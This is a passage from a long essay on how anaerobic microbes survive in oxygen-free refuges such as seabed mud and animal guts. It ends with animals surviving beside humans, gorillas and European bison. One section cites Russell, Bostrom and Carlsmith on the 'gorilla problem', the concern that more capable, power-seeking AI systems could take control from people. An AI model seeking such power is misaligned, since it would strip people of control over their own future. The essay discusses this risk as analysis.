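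Anaerobes in sediment are safest beneath water rich in plankton. Dead plankton feeds them after oxygen users have eaten the most digestible parts. Nearly all of this food comes from photosynthesis that releases oxygen. The refuge therefore depends on the same process that made the rest of the planet unlivable for anaerobes, and it disappears where that process is weak.

### The smallest refuge

The same reasoning sets a minimum size for an oxygen-free pocket inside a particle. Oxygen reaches a sphere from every side, so the interior is harder to protect than mud under a flat surface. For a sphere of radius $a$ that consumes oxygen uniformly, the concentration at the center is $C - Ra^2/(6\varphi D)$. It falls to zero when

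$$a = \sqrt{\frac{6\varphi D C}{R}} = \sqrt{3}\,L,$$

where $L$ is the depth that oxygen would reach in a flat bed of the same material. A ball of the coastal mud in the first example would need a radius of about 6 mm. The deep-sea mud with an uptake of 0.1 millimoles consumes oxygen so slowly that a ball of it would need a radius of about a third of a meter.

Smaller pockets must consume oxygen much faster to stay free of it. A particle 1 mm wide would have to consume oxygen about 140 times as fast, per unit volume, as the coastal mud does. Fresh organic matter crowded with bacteria may come close to this rate. The required rate is lower when a film of still water around the particle slows the supply of oxygen, or when the surrounding water is already poor in oxygen. With a tenth of the oxygen in the water, the minimum radius shrinks by a factor of about three.

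*How low can they go?* (Berg, Ahmerkamp and colleagues, 2022) lists the cores of marine snow among the few places near the Earth's surface where obligate anaerobes can live. Marine snow is made of clumps of dead plankton and sticky secretions that sink through the sea. Sinking thins the film of still water around each particle, which lets more oxygen reach the core. An oxygen-free core also lasts only until its food runs out or the particle breaks up, so the anaerobes must keep finding new particles.

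Whole bodies of water lose their oxygen in the same way, when microbes consume it faster than currents and mixing replace it. The Black Sea has no oxygen below 50 to 150 meters. Oxygen minimum zones are layers of oxygen-poor water beneath some of the most productive parts of the ocean. They lie under about 8% of its surface, and parts of them have no detectable oxygen.

The best sensors cannot detect oxygen below about 3 to 10 nanomoles per liter, and waves, eddies and plant roots keep bringing traces of it into water and mud that seem to have none. Berg and colleagues report that several microbes long classed as strict anaerobes, including some sulfate reducers and gut *Bacteroides*, can respire these traces and grow on them. This fits the tolerance that Rose and colleagues estimated for their gut bacterium, a thousandth of the present atmospheric level (PAL), or about 250 nanomoles per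 liter in water. At least some anaerobes can therefore live in refuges that let in a little oxygen, and even benefit from it.

### Anaerobes in oxygenated sediment for 35,000 years

Some anaerobes may also be able to survive until a refuge forms around them. In *Widespread deep-sea microorganisms in subseafloor geochemical cycling*, Hageman, Le Moine Bauer and colleagues (2026) analyzed DNA from 1,114 sediment samples at 60 deep-sea sites to find the microbial families whose abundance best tracked the amounts of oxygen, nitrate, ammonium and manganese. Oxygen made the greatest difference, and strict anaerobes such as sulfate reducers became common where it ran out.

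In one core from the Arctic Mid-Ocean Ridge, oxygen disappears about 120 cm below the sea floor, and anaerobes go from rare to common at that depth. Using radiocarbon dates from fossil shells, the team calculated that the sediment there had settled on the sea floor about 35,000 years earlier, give or take 900 years, and newer sediment had then slowly buried it. If the anaerobes arrived while the layer was still at the surface, they or their ancestors may have spent most of that time in the presence of oxygen.

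This conclusion depends on the cells having stayed in the same layer of sediment. Hageman and colleagues argue that buried microbes have too little energy to travel, and note that laboratory strains from some of the same groups show no sign of being able to swim. The conclusion also depends on oxygen having reached about as deep in the past as it does now. That is less certain, because the layer formed during the last ice age, and ocean productivity and oxygen consumption at the sea floor have changed greatly since then. Parts of the sediment may have lost their oxygen for long periods and regained it later.

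The study's DNA data give each group's share of the community, not its number of cells, so the anaerobes' share could rise because aerobes die off faster. DNA also does not distinguish living cells from recently dead ones. However, the anaerobes' share rises just where oxygen disappears, which suggests that at least some had remained alive.

Hageman and colleagues themselves find it hard to believe that the cells survived unprotected. In an earlier experiment, other researchers exposed *Dehalococcoides*, an anaerobe related to some of those in the cores, to oxygen. After 30 days it was no longer viable, and it showed no activity when it was then kept without oxygen for up to 262 days. The cells in the cores would have had to survive for 35,000 years, more than 400,000 times as long as that exposure.

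Researchers have suggested several ways that deep-sea anaerobes could survive where there is oxygen. They may have defenses that use less energy, or form spores, which are tough resting cells. Neighboring aerobes may remove superoxide and peroxide, or produce very little of either because their metabolism is so slow. Dissolved iron may neutralize some of the rest. The anaerobes may also have lived in tiny oxygen-free pockets.

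The calculation for particles makes the last explanation hard to support in well-oxygenated sediment. To stay free of oxygen, a pocket 1 mm wide would have to consume it so fast that even pure organic matter would last only a few months. Pockets could last much longer near the bottom of the oxygenated layer, where there is little oxygen to remove, but sediment takes thousands of years to reach that depth. Spores or very slow damage therefore seem more promising explanations, though nobody has tested either in these cells.

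Dormancy is common in the seabed. *Microbial turnover times in the deep seabed* cites estimates that sediments contain about as many dormant bacterial spores as active cells, and notes that many of the cells counted as active may be doing little more than maintaining themselves. Aerobes can endure as anaerobes do. According to *Aerobic microbial life persists in oxic marine sediment*, they are still alive in sediment that settled 101.5 million years ago.

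### Oxygen users and anaerobes in Japanese hot springs

Oxygen users and anaerobes live close together in five hot springs in Japan, in conditions more like those of the GOE. Li-Hau, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) chose these springs for *Metabolic Potential and Microbial Diversity of Late Archean to Early Proterozoic Ocean* because the water is rich in dissolved iron and holds only 6 to 30% as much oxygen as average seawater. They sequenced DNA from microbial mats and sediment and assembled 242 genomes.

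In four of the springs, the most abundant microbes were bacteria that combine iron with small amounts of oxygen. They made up 18 to 47% of the community. Cyanobacteria lived beside them and supplied oxygen. All five springs contained genes that anaerobes use to respire sulfate, although the water contained no detectable sulfide. Perhaps the iron removes the sulfide as soon as it forms.

Li-Hau and colleagues suggest that the iron users might help oxygen-sensitive species by quickly using up oxygen and so removing its reactive by-products. This would be the same shielding as in mud, but fuelled by iron instead of dead plankton. Such protection could then have begun as soon as cyanobacteria released oxygen into iron-rich water. The genes show what the microbes can do, but the team did not measure how fast any of them consumed oxygen or test whether the anaerobes fared worse without them. It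 measured oxygen in the spring water, but the anaerobes may live deeper in the mats and sediment, where diffusion alone could explain their survival.

In the fifth spring, Kowakubi, the most abundant bacteria instead belong to a group that uses hydrogen, and nearly all the archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) are methanogens, which produce methane. The methanogens make up only about 0.1% of the community, but they need neither oxygen nor food from photosynthesis.

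### Hydrogen at vents and in deep rock

Hydrogen forms naturally where water meets iron-rich rock from the Earth's mantle. The iron takes oxygen atoms from the water and leaves hydrogen behind. For the iron-bearing part of olivine, the most common mineral in such rock, the reaction is

$$3\,Fe_2SiO_4 + 2\,H_2O \rightarrow 2\,Fe_3O_4 + 3\,SiO_2 + 2\,H_2.$$

Sea-floor vents release this hydrogen into the ocean. Volcanic gases add more hydrogen at some vents, along with carbon dioxide. Methanogens combine the two:

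$$CO_2 + 4\,H_2 \rightarrow CH_4 + 2\,H_2O.$$

The reaction yields about 130 kilojoules per mole of methane under standard conditions. A methanogen uses part of this energy and some of the carbon dioxide to build its cell. It needs no sunlight and no organic matter from elsewhere. The rise of oxygen did not stop the supply of hydrogen, because the hydrogen comes from reactions in rock.

Radioactivity is another source of energy. Natural uranium, thorium and potassium in rock and sediment give off radiation that splits water, producing hydrogen and oxidizing substances in balanced amounts. In fractures 2.8 kilometers down in a South African gold mine, nearly the whole community is a single species of bacterium, *Desulforudis audaxviator*, which respires sulfate and uses hydrogen produced this way.

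Depth alone, however, does not protect anaerobes from oxygen. Seawater enters the volcanic crust through undersea mountains, flows through it for long distances, and can carry oxygen into the sediment above. At one site on the edge of the South Pacific Gyre, oxygen reached 0.9 meters down into the sediment from the sea and 15 meters up from the rock below.

Vent animals depend on the surface much more than the methanogens do. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* has no mouth or gut as an adult and relies on bacteria inside its body for food. Its blood brings them hydrogen sulfide from the vent and oxygen from the surrounding seawater. The bacteria combine the two and use the energy to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter. The worm also breathes oxygen. Photosynthesis near the surface produced that oxygen, and cold, sinking currents carried it to the sea floor.

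Under standard conditions, a mole of hydrogen releases about seven times as much energy when it reacts with oxygen as when a methanogen combines it with carbon dioxide. Vents can therefore support dense communities of large animals only because the water around them contains oxygen. If photosynthesis stopped, the deep sea would eventually run out of oxygen and the tubeworms would die, while methanogens at the same vents could continue. The animals do not need sunlight directly, but they depend on the oxygen that photosynthesis produces, so they are not survivors from the world before oxygen.

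### How much anaerobic life remains

According to *Microbial activity in the marine deep biosphere*, the first global estimate of microbial life in the seabed was $3.55 \times 10^{30}$ cells, more than half of all the microbes on Earth. It relied on carbon-rich sediment near land, which presumably holds more cells than the rest of the sea floor. Later estimates, which include the poorer sediments of the open ocean, are about a tenth as large, at 2.9 to $5.4 \times 10^{29}$ cells. Hoshino and Inagaki (2018), in *Abundance and distribution of Archaea in the subseafloor sedimentary biosphere*, estimate that 37% of the cells are archaea, the domain that includes the methanogens.

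Most of these cells live without oxygen. Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, modeled all the marine sediment of the past 2.59 million years. They divided it into zones according to whether microbes break down organic matter with oxygen, with sulfate, or by producing methane.

| Zone | Share of sediment volume | Share of organic carbon broken down | Power used | Median power per cell |
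|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2.7% | 6.9% | 20.3 gigawatts | $2.2 \times 10^{-18}$ watts |
| Sulfate | 33.0% | 64.5% | 14.6 gigawatts | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ watts |
| Methane | 64.3% | 28.6% | 2.4 gigawatts | $1.5 \times 10^{-20}$ watts |

Dividing each zone's power by its median power per cell gives a total of about $3 \times 10^{29}$ cells, roughly 97% of them in the two zones without oxygen. This is approximate because the calculation uses medians rather than averages, but anaerobes clearly make up the great majority of these cells. They are therefore a large part of life on Earth by cell number.

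The microbes in marine sediment together weigh about as much as those in the ocean's water. The sediment microbes make up 12 to 45% of the world's microbial biomass but only about 0.6 to 2% of all living biomass, most of which is plants.

Their share of energy is smaller still. Bradley and colleagues estimate that all life in these sediments uses 37.3 gigawatts of power, 0.08% of what photosynthesis captures in the sunlit ocean. Cells in the two anaerobic zones use about 17 gigawatts, or less than 0.04%. The small minority of cells with access to oxygen uses more than half of the total.

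The energy figure is probably too low for anaerobes as a whole. In the model, sediments break down about 22 trillion moles of organic carbon a year, while Jørgensen and colleagues estimate 212 trillion for the entire sea floor. Much of the difference probably comes from the fresh top layers, where decay is fastest and anaerobes are active just below the oxygen. Anaerobes also live in wetlands, in rock and inside animals, which these figures leave out. Even if seabed anaerobes used ten times as much energy as the model's estimate, the total would be under half a percent of what marine photosynthesis captures.

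The amount of energy each cell gets is also in dispute. Bradley and colleagues find that 84% of the cells live on less than $1.9 \times 10^{-19}$ watts, previously the lowest estimate of what a cell in nature needs to stay alive. *Sources and Fluxes of Organic Carbon and Energy to Microorganisms* states that calculations of this kind assume every cell in a zone takes an equal share. If many are dormant, the active ones get more. *Cell-specific rates of sulfate reduction and fermentation in the sub-seafloor biosphere* reports about $10^{-17}$ watts per cell for sulfate reducers in cores from Greenland, nearly 100 times the median in the model. Some buried communities are therefore much more active than the global figures suggest.

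Bradley and colleagues think most of the seabed has too little energy for cells to divide regularly or for their populations to evolve. The anaerobes there are numerous mainly because cells survive for so long, and new generations appear mostly in the richer mud near the sediment surface.

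## Anaerobes in guts

Some anaerobes live in animal guts, a refuge that first appeared about 1.8 billion years after the GOE began. The rise of oxygen made this refuge possible, because nearly all animals need oxygen to live. Yet a mammal's large intestine contains almost no oxygen, and anaerobes live there far more densely than they do in sea-floor mud.

### How anaerobes came to live in guts

*Commensal resilience* (Rose, Fansler and Zhu, 2025) lists the mammalian intestine, the ocean floor and other sediments as places where descendants of the ancient anaerobes now live. The ancestors of today's gut anaerobes lived elsewhere, probably in anoxic water and mud, and moved into animals only much later. Listing these habitats together can therefore give the false impression that anaerobes retreated into guts to escape oxygen.

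The spores that now carry many gut anaerobes between animals probably evolved in free-living ancestors. *Host adaptation in gut Firmicutes is associated with sporulation loss* (Browne, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 1,358 genomes of Firmicutes, a group that includes many of the gut's strict anaerobes. Biologists think the group began to form spores only once, early in its history, and the order at the base of its family tree lives outside guts.

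Microbes have continued to colonize guts since then. *Functional host-specific adaptation of the intestinal microbiome in hominids* finds signs that humans and other apes acquired new microbial lineages as they diverged from one another. Nutrition Insight's *Newly discovered fiber-digesting gut bacteria going extinct due to urbanization* reports that some cellulose-digesting bacteria in people are more closely related to strains in livestock than to strains in other primates. These bacteria therefore seem to have switched hosts.

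### How a gut stays nearly free of oxygen

Oxygen enters the gut mainly from the host's blood, and its pressure falls steeply along the way, as the figures below show. Most of the figures come from *Hyperoxia as a driver of gut dysbiosis* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The figure for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, comes from *Intestinal oxygen and microbiota crosstalk*. The gut measurements are from mice.

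| Place | Oxygen pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| Inhaled air | about 150 |
| Arterial blood | 90–100 |
| Contents of the duodenum | about 45 |
| Lining of the colon | below 10 |
| Contents of the colon | below 1 |

Bacterial numbers rise as oxygen falls, from 1,000–100,000 cells per milliliter in the small intestine to 100 billion–1 trillion in the colon. Two classes of mostly strict anaerobes account for more than 90% of the colon's microbes.

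Oxygen also declines from the wall of the gut toward the middle. *Systematic genomic analysis reveals the complementary aerobic and anaerobic respiration capacities* reports about half the atmospheric level of oxygen in the tissue beneath the lining and a tenth of that level in the mucus, 50 to 100 micrometers from the wall. There is nearly none about a millimeter from the wall, which is roughly as far as oxygen reaches into the mud beside fish cages.

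A pressure of 1 mmHg corresponds to about 0.13% oxygen, several times the 0.02% that Rose and colleagues give as the tolerance of the gut bacterium they engineered. A reading of "below 1" therefore does not prove that the colon is safe for strict anaerobes. Their abundance there is better evidence that the oxygen level is usually much lower.

The lining of the colon removes much of the oxygen before it reaches the contents. Bacteria ferment dietary fiber, which the host cannot digest, into short-chain fatty acids. One of these is butyrate, written here as butyric acid. Starting from a sugar released from the fiber, the reaction is, in outline,

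$$C_6H_{12}O_6 \rightarrow C_4H_8O_2 + 2\,CO_2 + 2\,H_2.$$

The cells of the lining absorb the butyrate and burn it in their mitochondria:

$$C_4H_8O_2 + 5\,O_2 \rightarrow 4\,CO_2 + 4\,H_2O.$$

Oxidizing a molecule of butyrate uses up five molecules of oxygen that might otherwise have diffused into the gut. The anaerobes produce butyrate as waste, so their waste fuels the process that protects them, as long as the host eats enough fiber.

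Facultative anaerobes respire oxygen that gets past the gut lining. They can grow with or without oxygen and are more common in the mucus than in the middle of the gut. Fats and other substances in the gut contents also react directly with oxygen.

How much each process contributes is uncertain. In *Microbes vs. chemistry in the origin of the anaerobic gut lumen*, Friedman, Bittinger and colleagues (2018) measured oxygen in ordinary mice and in germ-free mice, which are raised without microbes. Levels were almost the same in both along the whole gut, with practically none in the cecum, a pouch at the start of the large intestine. The team then sealed cecal contents in vials of air-saturated water. Contents from ordinary mice used up the oxygen in 0.3 to 1 hour, while those from germ-free mice took 2.5 to 18 hours, depending on how much material was in the vial. Adding *E. coli* to the germ-free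 contents made them consume oxygen much as the ordinary ones did.

Wu and colleagues take the similar readings as evidence that the host, rather than its microbes, creates the gradient. But germ-free mice have no bacteria to supply their gut lining with butyrate, so burning butyrate cannot explain why their guts are anoxic. Friedman and colleagues instead attribute the lack of oxygen to chemical reactions in the gut contents. These reactions are slow, but they may be enough in a healthy gut, where little oxygen leaks in. Microbes consume oxygen much faster, which would then matter most when more of it leaks in.

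The gut of each newborn animal has to become a refuge for anaerobes anew. Wu and colleagues describe oxygen-tolerant bacteria colonizing infants first and strict anaerobes following. *Microbial colonisation of the neonatal beef calf gastrointestinal tract* describes a similar sequence in the rumen, the large stomach chamber where cattle ferment grass. A newborn calf's rumen still contains oxygen. The mix of processes that keeps the gut free of oxygen varies among animals. *De novo metatranscriptomic exploration of gene function in the millipede holobiont* attributes the lack of oxygen in the guts of millipedes and other arthropods to facultative anaerobes.

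### What each side gains

The host gains energy from the partnership because it can use oxygen and the anaerobes cannot. According to Wu and colleagues, a cell makes about two molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, by fermenting a molecule of glucose, and 28 to 30 by burning it with oxygen. Most of the energy is therefore still in the fermentation products. When the product is butyrate, roughly three-quarters of the sugar's energy remains available to an organism that can burn the butyrate.

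In sediments, other anaerobes eventually break these products down to methane and carbon dioxide. Gut contents move too quickly for that. They turn over once or twice a day, according to *Hydrogen and formate production and utilisation in the rumen*, compared with years or decades in sediments. Only about 10% of the fermentable carbon in the rumen and 17% in the human large intestine ends up as these gases. The rest becomes fatty acids, which the host absorbs.

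In return, the anaerobes get fresh food every day, unlike most of those in the deep seabed. The host also benefits because an established community leaves little room for invading pathogens. But the two sides do not depend on each other equally. Germ-free mice can live and breed in the laboratory, while a gut anaerobe that can no longer grow anywhere else needs a host. Cattle depend on their microbes more than mice or people do, because the microbes turn grass into food they can use.

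### Crossing the open air

A lineage of gut microbes outlasts its host only if some of its cells reach another animal, usually through open air. Browne and colleagues report that at least half of the resident bacteria of the human gut form spores, which survive for weeks in the open. When a new host swallows the spores, bile acids in its intestine cause them to germinate.

Many lineages have lost the ability to form spores. To confirm this loss, the team soaked cultures of 41 species in 70% ethanol for four hours, which kills growing cells but not spores. None of the 15 species identified from their genomes as former spore-formers survived. Of the 26 that still had the genes, 12 survived, and researchers had originally isolated another nine from ethanol-treated feces.

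The former spore-formers have genomes 36% smaller on average and about half as many enzymes for processing carbohydrates. They also have fewer genes for making amino acids and vitamins, and seem to take more of these from their surroundings. In 9,966 samples of gut DNA from around the world, they were more abundant within a person but occurred in fewer people. Adapting closely to the gut seems to have helped them grow there but made them less able to spread.

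Gut anaerobes that don't form spores often depend on close contact between hosts to spread. *Bacteroides*, for example, pass from mother to offspring, as *Ecological Adaptations of Gut Microbiota Members and Their Consequences* notes. For *Social and environmental transmission spread different sets of gut microbes*, Raulo, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) tracked wild wood mice with electronic tags and sequenced bacterial DNA from their feces. Their model predicts that two mice that never meet share about 29% of their gut microbes, compared with 38% for two that are always together. Living on the same ground raised the shared portion only from about 28% to 29%. Anaerobes accounted for most of the effect of social contact, and oxygen-tolerant spore-formers for most of the effect of shared ground.

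"Strict" anaerobes can also be hardier than the name suggests, because a cell may stop growing in air without dying. Most *Bacteroides* species withstand long exposure, according to *Lessons from the model gut Bacteroidales Bacteroides fragilis and Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*. Tolerance can vary even within a species. AZoLifeSciences' *How Genetic Bonuses Help Gut Bacteria Adapt to Industrialization* (2026) reports that some strains of *Segatella copri*, a species that lives only in guts, carry extra genetic material and tolerate oxygen better. The researchers suggest that this could help them survive the journey to the next host, but have not yet shown that it does.

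### When the host changes

In the usual account of a disturbed gut, the exchange of butyrate for protection breaks down when antibiotics or an infection inflame the gut or kill the bacteria that make butyrate. The gut lining switches to a metabolism that uses less oxygen, so more oxygen leaks into the gut's contents, and facultative anaerobes multiply while strict ones decline. An inflamed gut also releases proteins that bind iron, which keeps the iron from both pathogens and resident bacteria. Rose, Fansler and Zhu point out that anaerobes faced the same two problems, more oxygen and less iron, during the Great Oxidation Event (GOE).

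Direct measurements support only part of this account. Zong, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Disruption of intestinal oxygen balance in acute colitis alters the gut microbiome*, chemically inflamed the intestines of mice and measured oxygen in the tissue and the gut contents at the same time. While the mice breathed ordinary air, the contents stayed very low in oxygen, even in the inflamed guts. The level rose in the inflamed guts when the mice breathed pure oxygen, which suggests that the barrier had weakened.

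The team also grew a community of human colon bacteria in a vessel for two weeks without oxygen, then supplied oxygen at 40 mmHg for two more. The bacteria consumed the oxygen so quickly that the instruments detected none in the liquid. Even so, butyrate fell, and several species that can break down the gut's protective mucus became more common. *E. coli* became less common, although it should flourish according to the usual account. Added oxygen can therefore change which anaerobes live in a gut and reduce what they provide to the host, even while the gut remains anoxic.

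Diet affects whether the gut community recovers after antibiotics. *Evolution of bacteria in the human gut in response to changing environments* describes an experiment in which mice on a normal diet quickly regained their original community, but mice on a diet without fiber did not.

The losses can become permanent over several generations. *Detrimental Impact of Microbiota-Accessible Carbohydrate-Deprived Diet on Gut and Immune Homeostasis* summarizes an experiment from *Diet-induced extinctions in the gut microbiota compound over generations* (2016), in which researchers gave mice a human gut community and fed them a low-fiber diet. After seven weeks, the mice had lost much of their bacterial diversity, and 15 weeks on a high-fiber diet did not fully restore it. When the mice bred on the low-fiber diet, more kinds of bacteria disappeared over the next generations. By the fourth generation,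 fiber alone no longer restored the community, and the researchers also had to give the mice bacteria from animals that had always eaten a high-fiber diet.

A bacterium that becomes scarce in a mother is less likely to reach her young, and if it doesn't reach them, restoring its food will not bring it back. This loss is probably most severe in laboratory mice, because they have few neighbors from which to regain lost bacteria.

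### Gut lineages missing from whole populations

Humans seem to have lost many gut lineages that other apes still have. Sanders, Sprockett and colleagues compared 9,460 bacterial genomes from humans and other primates in *Widespread extinctions of co-diversified primate gut bacterial symbionts from humans* (2023). They looked for bacterial groups whose family trees branched in parallel with those of their hosts, a sign that the bacteria had stayed with those hosts for millions of years. About 44% of such groups in African apes were missing from the human data, and about 54% were missing from industrialized populations. Only about 3% of the African ape groups without this pattern were missing from humans.

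Part of that contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the bacteria. Groups that often move between host species will not branch in parallel with their hosts and are also more likely to turn up in humans. The result still shows the danger of relying on one line of hosts. Ramanujan (2023) reports in *Humans have lost half of primate ancestors' gut bacteria, finds new study* that the senior author, Andrew Moeller, suspects most of the losses came early in human evolution, when our ancestors began to eat less leaf and fruit fiber and more animal fat and protein. Moeller also cautions that researchers have sampled too few people outside industrialized countries, so some of the missing groups may still exist in humans.

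Studies of such people have already found many unknown microbes. Merrill, Carter and colleagues (2022), in *Ultra-deep Sequencing of Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Recovers Vanishing Gut Microbes*, sequenced stool from 167 Hadza in Tanzania and compared it with samples from Nepal and California. In the most thoroughly sequenced samples, an adult Hadza gut held more than 800 bacterial species and a Californian one about 200. The team identified 124 species that are much more common in the Hadza than in industrialized populations. The Californian samples contained no spirochetes, a phylum of bacteria.

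All but four of the 124 species also occur in populations that are neither foraging nor industrial, though they are usually less common there than among the Hadza. The species that have become common in industrialized populations carry more genes for coping with oxidative damage. Merrill and colleagues suggest that inflammation or a change in the gut lining may let more oxygen into these people's guts, but they did not measure this.

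Old feces provide a rough check on the direction of change. *Reconstruction of ancient microbial genomes from the human gut* examined eight samples, 1,000 to 2,000 years old, from the southwestern United States and Mexico. Their microbes resembled those of people in non-industrial societies today more than those of people in industrial ones. Of the 181 genomes most likely to be both ancient and from the human gut, 39% belonged to previously undescribed species. Some of these species may have since died out, but the figure is not a count of extinctions, because 43% of the genomes that Merrill and colleagues recovered from living people were also missing from existing databases.

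Industrialized populations have grown enormously while losing these microbes. Some researchers suspect the losses contribute to autoimmune and metabolic disease, but any harm has not been obvious or immediate enough to make people preserve the microbes. Mutual benefit protected the gut community as a whole better than it protected particular lineages, because the host could change its diet and get by with the remaining species.

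Many of the lineages missing from humans now survive in chimpanzees and bonobos, both of which are endangered. A lineage that lives only in those apes will die out when they do, and may disappear sooner if the animals survive in poorer habitat. *Loss of protozoan and metazoan intestinal symbiont biodiversity in wild primates* compared the single-celled organisms and worms in the guts of monkeys in Tanzania's Udzungwa Mountains. Red colobus monkeys, which feed mainly on leaves, had about twice as many kinds in continuous protected forest as in an unprotected fragment, and the researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in the monkeys' gut bacteria. Yellow baboons, which eat a wider range of food and live mostly on the ground, showed no such difference.

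## Animals and peoples that survived alongside a stronger society

Oxygen spread wherever chemistry and currents allowed, with no intent to kill or spare the anaerobes. People, by contrast, hunt some animals and spare others, and they have done both to one another. An animal or a people living beside a stronger society can therefore die out because someone in that society wants its land or flesh, or survive because someone decides that it should.

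### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell as writing that gorillas now have "no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already compared the two situations in *Superintelligence* (2014), noting that people, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

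The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), doubts that intelligence alone explains human power over other species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. A single person without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of that power comes from what large groups have learned and built over generations, and it still has limits. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and develop technology, so the worry about AI does not depend on intelligence alone.

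The gorilla problem is about losing control, which is different from dying out. Gorillas have lost control of their future but still exist, so their situation shows what a species' survival can depend on once it has lost control.

### What keeps mountain gorillas alive

The latest full count of mountain gorillas is 1,063. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* describes the two surveys behind this total, which found 604 animals in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2015–2016, and at least 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest in 2018. The results of a newer census are not yet out, but a Ugandan official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) says preliminary data show an increase.

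All mountain gorillas live in two patches of mountain forest, covering 455 and 329 square kilometers, according to *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas*. Farmland surrounds both patches, and up to 820 people per square kilometer live around the Virungas.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two levels of protection, using records from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole area and removed snares. Gorilla groups that had grown used to people also received what the team calls extreme conservation, in which guards eventually stayed with each group throughout the day and veterinarians treated animals whose lives were in danger. These groups grew by 4.1% a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years. The others shrank by 0.7% a year, which would halve them in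 about a century.

Nobody assigned the gorillas to these treatments at random, so the groups might have differed in other ways. The team found no sign that food supply or group size limited breeding. In 1,000 simulations of the guarded groups, chance alone typically changed the growth rate by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the observed gap of 4.8 points.

Veterinary care could explain up to 40% of that gap. Veterinarians intervened 112 times, and growth would have been 2.2% instead of 4.1% if every animal they treated had died. Some would surely have recovered without treatment, so the true share is probably smaller. Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the guards' protection against poachers.

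Many of the injuries were accidental. Wounds from snares that poachers set for antelope accounted for 42 of the 112 interventions. But militias deliberately shot 15 of the 26 guarded gorillas that people killed during the study. Gorillas depend on human decisions, as Russell says, but no single person or government makes all of those decisions. Rangers, poachers, tourists and armed groups each make some of them.

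Protection on this scale is expensive. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometers, over 20 times the world average for such areas and roughly one person for every two gorillas. Tourists paid for much of this, but their visits may expose the gorillas to human diseases. Grants from conservation groups became especially important when fighting kept tourists away.

Grauer's gorilla, a closely related subspecies in eastern Congo, has fared much worse than the mountain gorilla. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that its population has fallen by about 60% in some 20 years, to fewer than 7,000 animals, though numbers have held fairly steady in a few places, including two community-managed reserves. Mountain gorillas are still far from recovered by conservationists' measures, and Senckenberg warns that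 their gains could quickly reverse without continued protection.

### The European bison as a refugee species

A population can also survive in habitat that suits it poorly. Kerley and colleagues (2012), in *Conservation implications of the refugee species concept and the European bison*, define a refugee species as one that can no longer reach its best habitat and lives only in poorer habitat, where it is less healthy and less numerous. Their example is the European bison, the continent's largest land animal, which many people associate with deep forest.

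On one account, bison originally grazed in open country. After the last ice age, forest replaced much of the grassland, and people hunted the animals and occupied the open land that remained. The surviving bison lived in forests, so naturalists concluded that bison were forest animals, and conservationists released new herds into forests. If the conclusion is wrong, these releases keep the animals in poor habitat. Computer models can produce the same error because their estimates of what a species needs are based on the places where people have recorded it.

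By the end of the 19th century, European bison remained in only two places, the Białowieża Forest between Poland and Belarus and the Caucasus Mountains. The last wild ones died in 1927. Only 54 were left, all in captivity, and every European bison alive today descends from 12 of them. Breeding programs have since returned the species to the wild, and it is now classed as near threatened, according to *Millennial processes of population decline, range contraction and near extinction*.

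Bones give some idea of how bison lived before this collapse. Plants under dense forest usually contain less of the heavier form of carbon than plants in the open, and this difference can be measured in the bones of animals that eat them. Bocherens, Hofman-Kamińska and colleagues (2015), in *European Bison as a Refugee Species?*, used carbon and nitrogen isotopes to study bison and other large plant-eaters from the first millennia after the ice age. Llamas, van Loenen and colleagues (2025), in *Coexistence, Extinction and Survival*, cite those results and the shape of bison skulls and teeth as evidence that bison are adapted to feeding in open country.

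Llamas and colleagues examined DNA from 135 ancient bison that lived over a span of more than 50,000 years. Dated remains of European bison became scarcer when forest cover increased, the opposite of what one would expect of a forest specialist. But the number of surviving bones is an imperfect measure of how many animals were alive, because some soils and climates preserve bone better than others.

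Researchers disagree about how long bison have been refugees. Critics of one reconstruction of the bison's former range argued that people had already pushed the animals into marginal habitat by 8,000 years ago. *Refugee species* (2012), the reconstruction team's reply, reports no evidence for this. The spread of forest could have reduced the bison's range at that time even if hunting had little effect.

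Others doubt that bison are tied to any one habitat. Humboldt University of Berlin's *New insights from European bison ecology* describes an analysis of the largest bison dataset yet compiled, which found that the animals are generalists that adjust to whatever is available. They also use cropland, even though it brings them closer to people. This weakens the claim that forest is unsuitable for them, but it does not show that they do equally well everywhere, since an animal may use a poor habitat when it has no better one.

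There is fairly good evidence that bison once lived in open country, but weaker evidence that living in forest is what keeps today's bison dependent on human care. A fair test would compare how well herds survive and breed in forest and in open country when people do not feed them. Even then, inbreeding would complicate the result, because a species descended from 12 animals might be weak in any habitat.

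The surviving range of animals displaced by a stronger species may show only where hunters and farmers left them alone, rather than which habitats suit them. This problem does not arise for the anaerobes of sea-floor mud, because the mud still suits them.

### Large animals lost after people arrived

Gorillas and bison survived, so judging from them alone would repeat the survivorship bias that affects the study of ancient microbes. Within the past 50,000 years or so, most of the largest land animals disappeared from Australia and the Americas, including giant kangaroos, mammoths and ground sloths.

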